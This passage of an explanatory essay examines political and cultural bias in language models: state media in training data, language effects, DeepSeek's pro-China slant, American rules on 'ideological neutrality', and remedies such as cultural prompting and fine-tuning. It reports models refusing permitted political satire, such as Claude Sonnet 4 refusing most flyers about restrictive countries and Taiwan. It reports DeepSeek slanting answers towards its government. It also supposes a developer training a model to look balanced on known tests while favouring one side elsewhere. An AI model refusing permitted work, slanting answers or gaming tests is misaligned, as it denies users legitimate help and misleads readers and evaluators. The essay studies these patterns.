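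These two studies are also experiments, but they test the effect of language. They show that asking in Chinese causes more favourable answers, but not why. Chinese writers might describe their government more warmly than English-language writers do, even if the state did not tell them what to write. In several models, answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not consistently to Britain or the United States. This pattern is consistent with the influence of state media, but also with a public that has come to share the state's view.

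The sixth study is purely correlational. It covers 37 countries that each contain at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland. The researchers asked four models about each country's politics in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when answering in the national language rather than in English. The pattern remained when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. However, countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and the researchers searched a corpus for state text only for China.

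Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results. The argument is convincing for Chinese, because state-controlled media text is in the training corpus, the models have memorised some of it, and training a model on more of it has the predicted effect. Extending the argument to the other countries is plausible.

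The researchers repeated some of the original tests because companies have since retired the models they used. *Model Audit*, part of the study's companion website, compares Chinese and English answers from nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The comparison excludes any question that a model refused in either language, and two of the models refused more than a fifth of the questions. The researchers also report, in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that the link with press freedom holds for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The slant has therefore persisted through several generations of models. The repeated tests don't strengthen the causal evidence, because they did not include the pretraining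 experiment.

Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models in the past. Officials were deliberately trying to persuade newspaper readers. Models learned from the resulting text, but probably nobody intended the effect on American chatbots. The researchers expect governments to try to influence models on purpose in future, if they have not started already.

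### How much depends on the developer

DeepSeek differs from the American models because the Chinese state can regulate its developer as well as influence its training data. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o did for 99 per cent of their questions, in both Chinese and English.

The gap between a model's answers in different languages is one clue to whether its bias is deliberate. However, according to *Model Audit*, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small gap because its English answers are already strongly favourable. In English, it describes China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase. *Cross-Model Audit*, another part of the website, allows for this by comparing different models in the same language. There, the odds that V4 Pro gives the more favourable answer are about 40 times those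 of the average model.

A slant that comes only from Chinese text should be strongest in Chinese, as it was in the Llama experiment. A slant that is just as strong in English suggests that the developer added something, although training on an unusually large amount of Chinese text might also produce the slant in English.

Models from different countries also disagree about much more than China. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models from eight countries to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using only the prompt "Tell me about" and a name. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively the writer of the description seemed to view the person. Asking for a description resembles ordinary use more than a questionnaire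 does, but a model's bias could also affect its ratings.

Both the language of the prompt and the developer's region affected the ratings. The contrast was greatest when models answered in the language of their developer's region. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Buyl and colleagues also found differences within countries. American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, largely in line with their reputations, and Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home.

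The study's title attributes the models' views to their creators, but a developer's location affects the text it collects, the people it hires to rate answers and the laws it must obey, as well as its aims. The study can't separate these influences. Teuken, from the German project OpenGPT-X, is a clearer case because its developers set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its French and Spanish answers were outliers at the progressive end of the researchers' map, which shows that the model was unusual but not that it succeeded in representing Europeans.

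### Can a model's behaviour reveal intent?

Few developers state their intentions as openly as Teuken's did, so outsiders look for signs in the outputs. One sign is whether the skew appears before post-training. A base model has been through pretraining only, so any skew in it should reflect its corpus. Skew that first appears later must come from the developer's own examples and rewards.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models with their base versions. They wrote short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a military plane strays into foreign airspace and the other side shoots it down. They swapped the countries' names and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral about China. The seventh behaved so differently that it may already have had some post-training.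 After post-training, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version was nearly neutral, but the odds that its finished version would side with China were about 18 to 1. It was also the only model that ended up clearly on China's side. The general pattern is less certain than the result for Qwen, because a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight if the direction of each shift were random.

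These results can be reconciled with the seemingly contrary finding of Waight and colleagues that pretraining could create a slant. Every version in the Llama experiment had the same post-training, so the differences between them must have come from the extra pretraining. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a base model that looks neutral in a multiple-choice test may still hold associations that emerge only once post-training has taught it to answer questions. The studies also covered different topics, and opinions about an airspace dispute could depend mainly on post-training even if descriptions of the Communist Party depend heavily on the corpus.

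Even a skew that clearly comes from post-training may be unintentional. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell a deliberate political aim from a side effect of training a model to be helpful or harmless. Post-training also made models mention Japan far more often, although their developers had no obvious reason to promote it.

Comparing a model's skew with the shares of different views in its training corpus may also help distinguish unplanned bias from deliberate promotion. If they match, the developer probably did not alter the skew, but the people who wrote the documents may still have promoted their views deliberately. In CulturaX, up to 24 per cent of the documents on some political subjects contain state text. A model that reproduced those shares exactly would be passing on the result of a deliberate campaign.

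Deliberate promotion would probably also concentrate on politically sensitive topics. The state text in CulturaX does, but Qwen's preference for China was equally strong in disputes over charged subjects, such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes, and routine ones, such as trade and fishing-related maritime boundaries. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", and disfavoured one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland". This looks more like a broad association than a list of forbidden opinions. However, the test left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the subjects on which a censor would be most likely to intervene.

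### Who may be satirised

Refusals look like better evidence of a developer's decision, because a base model has not learned to refuse. The Oversight Board studied refusals in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. In March 2026, it asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) do not.

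The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the freer ones. The prompts were in English and came from an address in Australia, where such flyers are legal. These figures are averages, and refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
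| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google makes both Gemini models, but only one protected foreign rulers. A company policy against satirising kings would presumably have applied to both, so the difference suggests an accident of training.

The models' explanations don't show whether the bias is deliberate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it could not criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that such statements don't reliably explain why a model refused.

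Taiwan has no enforced laws against criticising the authorities, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other freer places. The Board's table also shows Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate rising from about 3 per cent for those places to 25 per cent for Taiwan, which contradicts the Board's statement that this model never refused. The rows for the Google and DeepSeek models appear to be swapped, because the figures match the DeepSeek models' overall rates. If so, DeepSeek-V3 was more reluctant to mock Taiwan's leaders, which Beijing is unlikely to have wanted. Models may have learned to avoid whatever their training associates with danger or controversy, including the subject of Taiwan.

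When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused equally often for both groups of countries (41 per cent). When they did answer, they were more likely to say that users should support the governments of the freer places, so it would also be wrong to conclude that they preferred autocrats. They were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but 57 per cent of those answers mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent of the equivalent answers about freer places. Advice not to march in Riyadh may therefore reflect the danger to the marcher. The models will still help a protester in Brisbane to criticise her own government but not the Saudi one.

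The DeepSeek models were an exception on China. In the opinion questions, all 60 of V3's answers and 84 per cent of R1's 56 supported the Chinese authorities' position. On Cambodia, more than 60 per cent of each model's answers also supported the authorities, but on Turkey only 2 per cent of R1's did, so R1 did not favour governments in general. The Board ran both models on Google's cloud service with the extra safety filters off, so the slant must be in the models themselves and not in a filter on DeepSeek's own website.

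Outputs can suggest intent when several signs point to it, as with DeepSeek on China. Its slant appears in both languages and favours the developer's own government more than any other in the Board's test. For the American models' refusals, the signs conflict, and the Board says it cannot determine the cause.

### What governments ask of developers

Laws and contracts are better evidence of intent than outputs because they state the aim. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies offering such services to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason to shape what its models write about the Communist Party. The rule is not enough to determine how much of DeepSeek's slant comes from compliance and how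 much from its training data.

The United States has no comparable rule for public chatbots, but it sets conditions for the models its government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological biases and social agendas it is meant to exclude.

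In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued a memo on how to carry out the order. GovExec (2025) reports that, under the memo, models should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require compliance in their contracts and to let staff report outputs that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

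Agencies are still putting this into practice. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations urged it to drop the principles as "ill-defined", but welcomed other changes to the draft. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also had major objections, and the principles were among the disputed points, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA issued its clause about a week before 6 October, when Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work. Later that month, the Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance on the two principles, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on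 AI procurements*.

China's rule requires every public AI service to uphold specified values, while the American rule covers government purchases and requires neutrality. But a government can still promote a view through its definition of neutrality. If a model mentions racial diversity in an answer about hiring, one official may see ideology and another a relevant fact, so a developer that wants the contract has to guess which official will judge the answer. If the developer sells the same model to everyone, that guess could also affect the answers the public gets.

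Buyl and colleagues doubt that ideological neutrality is possible. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that a democracy should let opposing views compete openly instead of seeking a neutral position. Neutrality is difficult even if one doesn't go that far. "Paris is the capital of France" is neutral enough, but there is no agreed neutral answer to whether an adult son should consult his parents before changing jobs.

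The American rule also fits distributional bias poorly. Under the memo, as quoted by GovExec, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and "manipulate" suggests intent. The word does not describe a model whose answers assume that everyone tips 20 per cent.

### Does intent matter?

Intent clearly affects blame. A company that trains a model to praise a ruler has done something worse than a company that failed to notice how the web text in its training data described him. But people also hold one another responsible for carelessness. A car maker, for example, has to answer for faulty brakes even if it didn't intend the fault.

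Wanting to persuade people is not wrong in itself. Waight and colleagues also examined vaccination schedules, and their results suggest that public health authorities influence models' answers in much the same way as state media. A health ministry that publishes its schedule everywhere hopes that parents will follow it, and few people would call that propaganda. State media is more objectionable because the state can also silence people who would contradict it, so the training data contains its claims without the replies.

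A stronger reason to treat deliberate promotion separately is that someone who plants a view has a motive to hide it. A developer could train a model to give balanced answers to well-known test questions while favouring one side elsewhere. The source of a view can also be lost without anyone hiding it. Most of the state text in CulturaX came from sites with no known link to the government or the press, and an American assumption about dinner times isn't labelled as American either. Still, a developer can help researchers investigate an unplanned skew, whereas it would resist an investigation of one it had planned.

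The difference matters most when a developer tries to correct the bias. People who write about tipping in Ohio won't change their prose because a developer filters it, but a propaganda department might reword its articles, move them to other sites or publish them in more languages. Waight and colleagues think authoritarian governments are well placed to do this. State outlets often leave their articles free for anyone to copy, while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls or, like the New York Times, sue to stop AI companies from using them without payment.

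Unplanned bias can also return when a developer trains a new model on new text, but nobody is reshaping it to escape the last correction, as someone deliberately promoting a culture's views could. I think this is the best argument for caring about intent, because it affects how people should respond.

Whether a bias was intended makes no difference to someone reading an answer. Waight and colleagues looked at a sample of political requests that people had made to ChatGPT in Chinese and found that half were for text such as school essays and work documents. A student who asks for an essay on Xi Jinping gets the same essay whether or not anyone intended the bias, and may hand it in.

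Defenders of the distinction can answer that intent shapes the text. Propagandists choose their claims carefully and repeat them in fixed wording, which is easy for a model to learn. In the Llama experiment, scripted articles shifted answers more than other state-controlled news on similar topics. Deliberate text may therefore have a larger effect per article. That is a good reason to measure the size of each effect, which doesn't require knowing who intended it.

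Unplanned bias may also be harder to notice. Reporters wrote about Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's answers within days of R1's release because they knew what to look for. Nobody had a similar reason to check for cultural assumptions in models' answers about dinner times. Someone who does notice has no ministry or editor to complain to, only a developer that can truthfully say it never meant to offend. But that developer has little reason to defend the mistake, so unplanned errors may be easier to correct once someone finds them. ChatGPT later got the Madrid tip right, whereas complaints from abroad are unlikely to change what a Chinese company may let its model say about the party.

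A developer that knows about a skew and leaves it in place has made a choice. Since May 2026, any company that follows the research has known that its models probably describe Chinese leaders more warmly in Chinese than in English. If its next model does the same, the company has at least accepted the result. It could reply that accepting a result is different from wanting it. Models have far more skews than any company could correct at once, and each correction requires somebody to decide what is fair, such as how to describe Xi Jinping. These difficulties are a reasonable excuse for leaving some skews uncorrected, but a weak excuse for not telling users about the known ones.

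## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

A user can ask for a local answer, a developer can retrain the model or have it state its assumptions, and a designer can change how readily people rely on the model's answers. Most tests of these remedies measure how closely the answers match survey responses, and very few measure what users go on to write or believe.

### Asking for a local answer

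Cultural prompting takes one extra sentence and works in any chatbot. Tao and colleagues repeated their ten survey questions after telling each OpenAI model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. The answers moved closer to those of the country's people for 71 per cent of countries with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with GPT-4 and 81 per cent with GPT-4-turbo. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and a country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is a large improvement but still leaves a gap about as large as the one between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay's.

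The prompt brought GPT-4o much closer to some countries but took it further from others. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while its distance from Finland, which it had matched closely by default, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. Prompting brought it closer to Japanese, Indian and Iranian survey answers but took it further from American and French ones. DeepSeek even came closer to French answers when told to answer as a Japanese person (a distance of 109) than when told to answer as a French one (209).

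Better prompts reduce cultural bias but don't eliminate it. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for more effective wordings. This further improved the average cultural match, but the models still failed for some countries.

The way a prompt mentions the country matters too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They covered 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya, and asked each question in the local language. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the model's answer and the distribution of answers from people in that country. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap, compared with asking the same model in English without naming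 a country.

| Model | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

These reductions look small partly because no model could have closed the gap completely. The models gave one answer per question, so if a population splits evenly between yes and no, either answer leaves a gap of 0.5. The gap narrowed most on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and least on matters such as trust in institutions. The prompts did little to narrow the gap for Britain, Canada and the United States.

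Real users would be most likely to say "I am from X", but this helped least with three of the four models. That is not necessarily a fault, since a user being Egyptian is no obvious reason for a model to change its own answer about God. Asking for a forecast worked best, but a forecast describes what other people think, which is a descriptive norm and not advice.

Writing in the local language was no substitute for naming a country. It reduced Gemini's gap by 3 per cent but increased the other three models' gaps, Qwen's by 11 per cent. Language may help more when a country is also named. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that switching to the local language made models' ratings of everyday behaviour in named societies modestly more accurate.

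All of these prompts depend on the user noticing that something is missing. A reader who assumes the American tipping custom is universal has no reason to ask about Spain, while someone who already knows that Spaniards rarely tip has little need for the answer. In the writing experiments, most people who used a slanted assistant thought it was balanced, so many users who would benefit from these prompts will probably never use them.

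Software could add the user's location automatically, which would help a Jordanian who has never thought about a chatbot's defaults. But according to Tao and colleagues' figures, it would have made GPT-4o worse for Finns. It would also give a Korean student in Amman answers suited to Jordanians. Miao and colleagues, who used country labels in their own tests, warn that such labels can reinforce the idea that everyone in a country shares one culture.

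### How a better match becomes a stereotype

Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people would answer yes to a question and 40 per cent would answer no. A model that predicts each person's answer from their country alone is right 60 per cent of the time if it always answers yes. If it instead reproduces the country's disagreement, by answering yes at random 60 per cent of the time, it is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model therefore scores best by never giving the minority's answer.

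The models that predicted people's survey answers from their age, education and other details showed a similar tendency towards the typical answer. Zhong and colleagues found that this tendency was stronger in larger models. The share of people whose predicted answers were more typical of their group than their real answers rose from 28 per cent in a small version of Llama to 55 per cent in a large one, and from 69 to 83 per cent in Qwen 2.5. The small Qwen model was less accurate with the personal details than without them, so its loss of individuality brought no gain in accuracy.

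When the researchers replaced the list of labels describing a user with an artificial conversation about careers or investments, the share for GPT-5.1 fell from 81 to 32 per cent. They present this as a partial cure, but GPT-5.1's predictions also became less accurate. Their average correlation with people's real answers was 0.54 after the career conversations and 0.57 after the investment ones, compared with 0.58 when the model had no information about the person. The predictions were less stereotyped but did not match individuals any better, perhaps because a conversation about pensions reveals little about someone's views on divorce.

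### Retraining on survey answers

Fine-tuning a finished model on survey answers means users don't have to ask. It can also take little computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used less than 15 minutes on each of two small models.

The researchers tested the models on one question, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the models' answers with those of real respondents from 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it represented worst, using those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions.

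For Bielik, a Polish model, the five groups were all American. Although the fine-tuning had not mentioned God, it reduced the gap between Bielik and these groups by an average of 17 per cent. It also made the match with Chinese groups 50 per cent worse. Bielik seems to have learned to give higher answers for everybody, which brought it closer to Americans and Slovaks but misrepresented the Chinese, most of whom chose 1. After the training, the five groups that Bielik represented worst were all older Chinese people. The average across all the groups outside the training showed no significant change, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the worse match with Chinese groups.

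The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, whose five worst groups were all Chinese, and four of them ended up worse off. The test covers only one question and two small models, so the percentages may not carry over to other topics. It still shows why developers should check the groups they did not set out to help.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a more general drawback. They fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had the models answer as people from those countries. Every model then matched real respondents more closely, by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but its answers differed less from country to country. On a measure of those differences, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and the fine-tuned models all below 11.

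Training meant to teach the models about different cultures thus made their answers for those cultures more alike. The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people did. Human respondents used an average of 3.6 of the available options per question, while the models used close to one. As in the 60-per-cent example, a model can raise its score by learning the majority's answer and losing the others.

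Adjusting a model while it runs, without retraining it, has a related problem. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) changed the internal signals of three open models to shift the models along the two dimensions of the survey map. Pushing a model along one dimension often moved it along the other too. For example, a developer who wanted less individualistic answers could also get more religious ones.

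### A model for Sri Lanka

International surveys may leave out what matters most in a particular country. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) therefore ran their own survey of 205 Sri Lankans, in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They kept 40 values that a majority endorsed, such as hospitality, modesty and respect for tradition. They then used a language model to turn Sri Lankan news articles into about 150,000 training examples, each explaining how a situation supports one of the values, and machine-translated the examples into Sinhala.

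The best result came from Qwen3.5-4B, whose accuracy rose from 61 to 86 per cent on a 1,000-item test of whether either, both or neither of two statements was justifiable. In Sinhala alone, its accuracy rose from 49 to 80 per cent.

Part of this gain came from better formatting rather than values. Before the training, 18 per cent of the model's answers were in an unusable format, and afterwards none were. Among usable answers, accuracy rose from about 75 to 86 per cent. The training also included 50,000 general examples in Sinhala, so some of the remaining gain may come from a better command of the language. Another model, Aya-Expanse, fell from 73 to 57 per cent after similar training.

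Gemma-4-31B, a larger general model from Google, scored 95 per cent without any of this training. Large models may already have learned a good deal about Sri Lankan values, or the test may mostly measure general ability. The second explanation seems likely, because many of the 40 values, such as health and determination, are not specific to Sri Lanka, and telling models to take a Sri Lankan or a universal view barely changed their answers.

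The researchers also had to decide who counts as Sri Lankan. The survey included Tamil speakers, but the training examples and the test are in Sinhala and English only. The researchers say they left Tamil out because of the work involved, and they plan to add it. The majority rule is harder to fix by adding data, because it excludes any value that matters greatly to a minority and little to everyone else. Each training example also supports the value it covers, so none shows two Sri Lankan values in conflict. A local model can therefore overlook the values of minorities within a country, as a global model overlooks the country's.

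### What regional models inherit

Few countries can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many regional projects adapt one from abroad. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models for South-East Asia built on Nemotron 3, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. An earlier version of SEA-LION was built on Alibaba's Qwen. For version 4.8, the developers continued the pretraining with text that included Burmese, Indonesian, Khmer, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, then did their own post-training. For the larger model, the extra pretraining took less than eight days on 32 processors.

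The adaptation raised both models' scores on the developers' own test of South-East Asian languages, from 49 to 63 for the larger model and from 46 to 52 for the smaller one. The test covers skills such as reasoning and following instructions as well as cultural knowledge, so the scores show that the models became more useful in the region, but they don't measure whose values the models express.

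A regional model keeps much of what its base model learned from the base's original corpus, and it can also keep the base's tokeniser. SEA-LION 4.8 keeps its base's tokeniser, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao or Tamil text as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser did. Less Khmer text therefore fits in the model's context window, and AI Singapore warns that more training text may bring diminishing returns. The continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text, so any improvement in Filipino had to carry over from other languages.

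Post-training can introduce another outside influence. SEA-LION learned partly by imitating a stronger "teacher" model, which showed it what to write next at each step. This passes on the teacher's skills, but it could also pass on its cultural defaults. A regional model built on Qwen might keep some of Qwen's tendency to favor China in international disputes unless its developers tested for that and trained it out.

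A model's origin is therefore a poor guide to whose values it expresses. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) makes this point about general models, and Czolgowski and Iyasele's results illustrate it. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents less closely than American or Slovak ones, because it kept rating God's importance at 7 or 8, while the Chinese average is 2.8.

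Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three local models, Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini when asked to forecast a local person's answer. This does not show that the local models represent people worse, because the researchers measured how much naming the country improved each model's answers over its own default in English. A model whose default was already closer to local values would have had less room to improve. At least two of the three were also much smaller than the leading general models.

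### Saying what an answer assumes

A developer could change how the model presents an answer without changing the model's values. A chatbot asked how much to tip could write "In the United States, 15 to 20 per cent", ask where the restaurant is, or list the customs of several countries. The reader in Madrid would learn from any of these that the custom varies, which the original answer left out.

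Stating the assumption is the least demanding remedy, since it adds only a few words to each answer. It depends on the model identifying the assumption, which is easy for a phone number but hard for advice about a family quarrel. Someone who assumes that adults make their own decisions about work, for example, would not naturally think to say so.

Asking the user is more reliable but interrupts her. A rough rule is to ask when

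chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

If a user takes five seconds to say which country they are in and a wrong guess wastes a minute, whether the chatbot should ask depends on how often it guesses wrong. After one clue to the user's country, the models that Miao and colleagues tested were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, guessing wastes an average of 12 seconds (0.2 × 60), so the chatbot should ask. If it is wrong 2 per cent of the time after two clues, guessing wastes an average of about one second, so asking would take more time than it saves. When the user needs an emergency number, a wrong answer could be fatal, so the chatbot should ask or give the number for each likely country.

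A model that lists several views does not have to guess which one suits the reader, but someone has to choose which views to include. If the model chooses them, the list can have the same American skew as a single answer. A list is also longer, and readers may just take the first item.

There seems to be no published experiment showing whether any of these three formats changes what users believe about a culture. The best evidence concerns what people say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary chatbot. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some meant including unpopular views. A list of customs would please those who wanted unpopular views more than those who wanted expert opinion.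 Many people also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do if asked. This suggests a compromise in which the chatbot gives a short answer, states its assumption, and provides alternatives on request.

### The voice people like and the voice they check

The remaining option is to change how people read the answer. General warnings have done little in the experiments so far, and showing sources helps only the few people who look at them.

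The voice in which a chatbot gives advice can matter much more. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested this in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women advise families on pregnancy, vaccination and newborn care, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model. They saw pictures of WhatsApp conversations with four imaginary chatbots, which gave the same health information in different voices. One was neutral, one cited colleagues in general ("84% ASHAs in your block", ASHA being the workers' official title), one told a story about a fellow worker, and one spoke for the health department.

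The workers first chose which chatbot they preferred from each pair. They then read advice, some correct and some wrong, and said whether they would follow each piece. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were harder, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a clinic and her family objects. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for routine questions and the second is for harder ones.

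| Voice | Comparisons won | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow worker's story | 53 of 61 | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| Colleagues in general | 36 of 61 | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% |
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 90% / 89% | 9% / 7% |

The workers liked the fellow worker's voice best and followed almost all of its advice. They liked the health department's voice least, but they followed most of its correct advice and rejected nearly all of its wrong advice, which Wadhwa and colleagues call calibrated trust. In interviews, workers said that the story felt like talking to a colleague who would not judge them, while the official tone reminded them of their training and made them stop and compare.

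The percentages are based on few cases. They imply that workers followed wrong advice in 34 of 36 cases when it came in the fellow worker's voice, and in 2 of 25 when it came in the health department's. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. The workers were also judging pictures, and nobody's health depended on their answers.

This doesn't mean chatbots should sound official, because these workers could tell when the "health department" got the government's guidelines wrong. They knew the guidelines and had an average of 15 years' experience. A tourist who reads an official-sounding claim about tipping in Spain has no such training, and the official voice might make her believe it.

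The result for the fellow worker's voice is more worrying for efforts to make AI culturally familiar. A developer can give a chatbot a local name, local idioms and a friendly manner far more easily than it can change the model's values. If familiarity makes people check less, a chatbot that sounds local but gives advice based on American values could have more influence than one that sounds foreign. The anthropologist Barkin has a similar fear about AI that is fluent in Indonesian. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest varying the voice to suit the situation, and judging a chatbot by whether users can tell good advice from bad rather than by how much they like it.

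### Which default?

Even a perfectly controllable model would need a default, and somebody would have to choose it. Suppose a woman in Shanghai asks a chatbot what to consider when planning her wedding. In an earlier conversation, she told it that she is a practising Christian. The chatbot has to decide how prominently to mention a religious ceremony.

Answers to the survey question about God give a rough idea of what each possible rule implies. The average answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States.

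| The default follows | What it implies here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's country | Leave religion out, or mention it last | Treats a minority as if it were not there |
| The user's stated values | Start with the church service | Needs personal information that many users have not given |
| A world average | Mention religion as one consideration among many | Describes no actual society |
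| A stated principle | For example, present religious and civil ceremonies as equal options | Somebody has to choose the principle |

Following the country is complicated because a country can have more than one "typical" answer. In the United States, the average answer is 6.7, but the most common is 10, which 39 per cent of people chose. A chatbot that followed the average would treat Americans as moderately religious, while one that followed the most common answer would treat them as devout.

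A world average depends on how it weights countries. If the world consisted only of these three countries, weighting them equally would produce an average of 5.3. Weighting them by population would produce about 3.6, because China has some 1.4 billion people and Slovakia about 5 million. Neither figure is more correct, since the choice depends on whether the average should treat societies or individuals as equals.

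Following the user's own values serves the woman in Shanghai best, but it requires the chatbot to remember her religion, which she may not want a company to store. The chatbot could also end up telling people only what they already think. And it doesn't yet know a new user's values, so the developer still needs another rule for new users.

One advantage of a stated principle is that users can read and object to it. It can't be neutral, though. Presenting religious and civil weddings as equal options will seem fair to many people, but a devout family may feel that the chatbot has already taken a side. The idea that each couple should choose for themselves is also close to the self-expression values that models already lean towards.

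Different questions need different rules. Emergency numbers and units of measurement should follow the user's location, because they don't involve anyone's identity and a wrong answer is useless. There is a stronger case for basing advice about marriage or religion on what the user has said about herself, with a published principle for when she has said nothing. Someone would still have to choose that principle, and a vote among users would not easily settle it. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample, fewer than a quarter of people asked for any one value apart from truthfulness. The 1,500 participants were all English-speaking online workers and included samples designed to represent Britain and the United States, so a vote among them would have heavily overrepresented those two countries.
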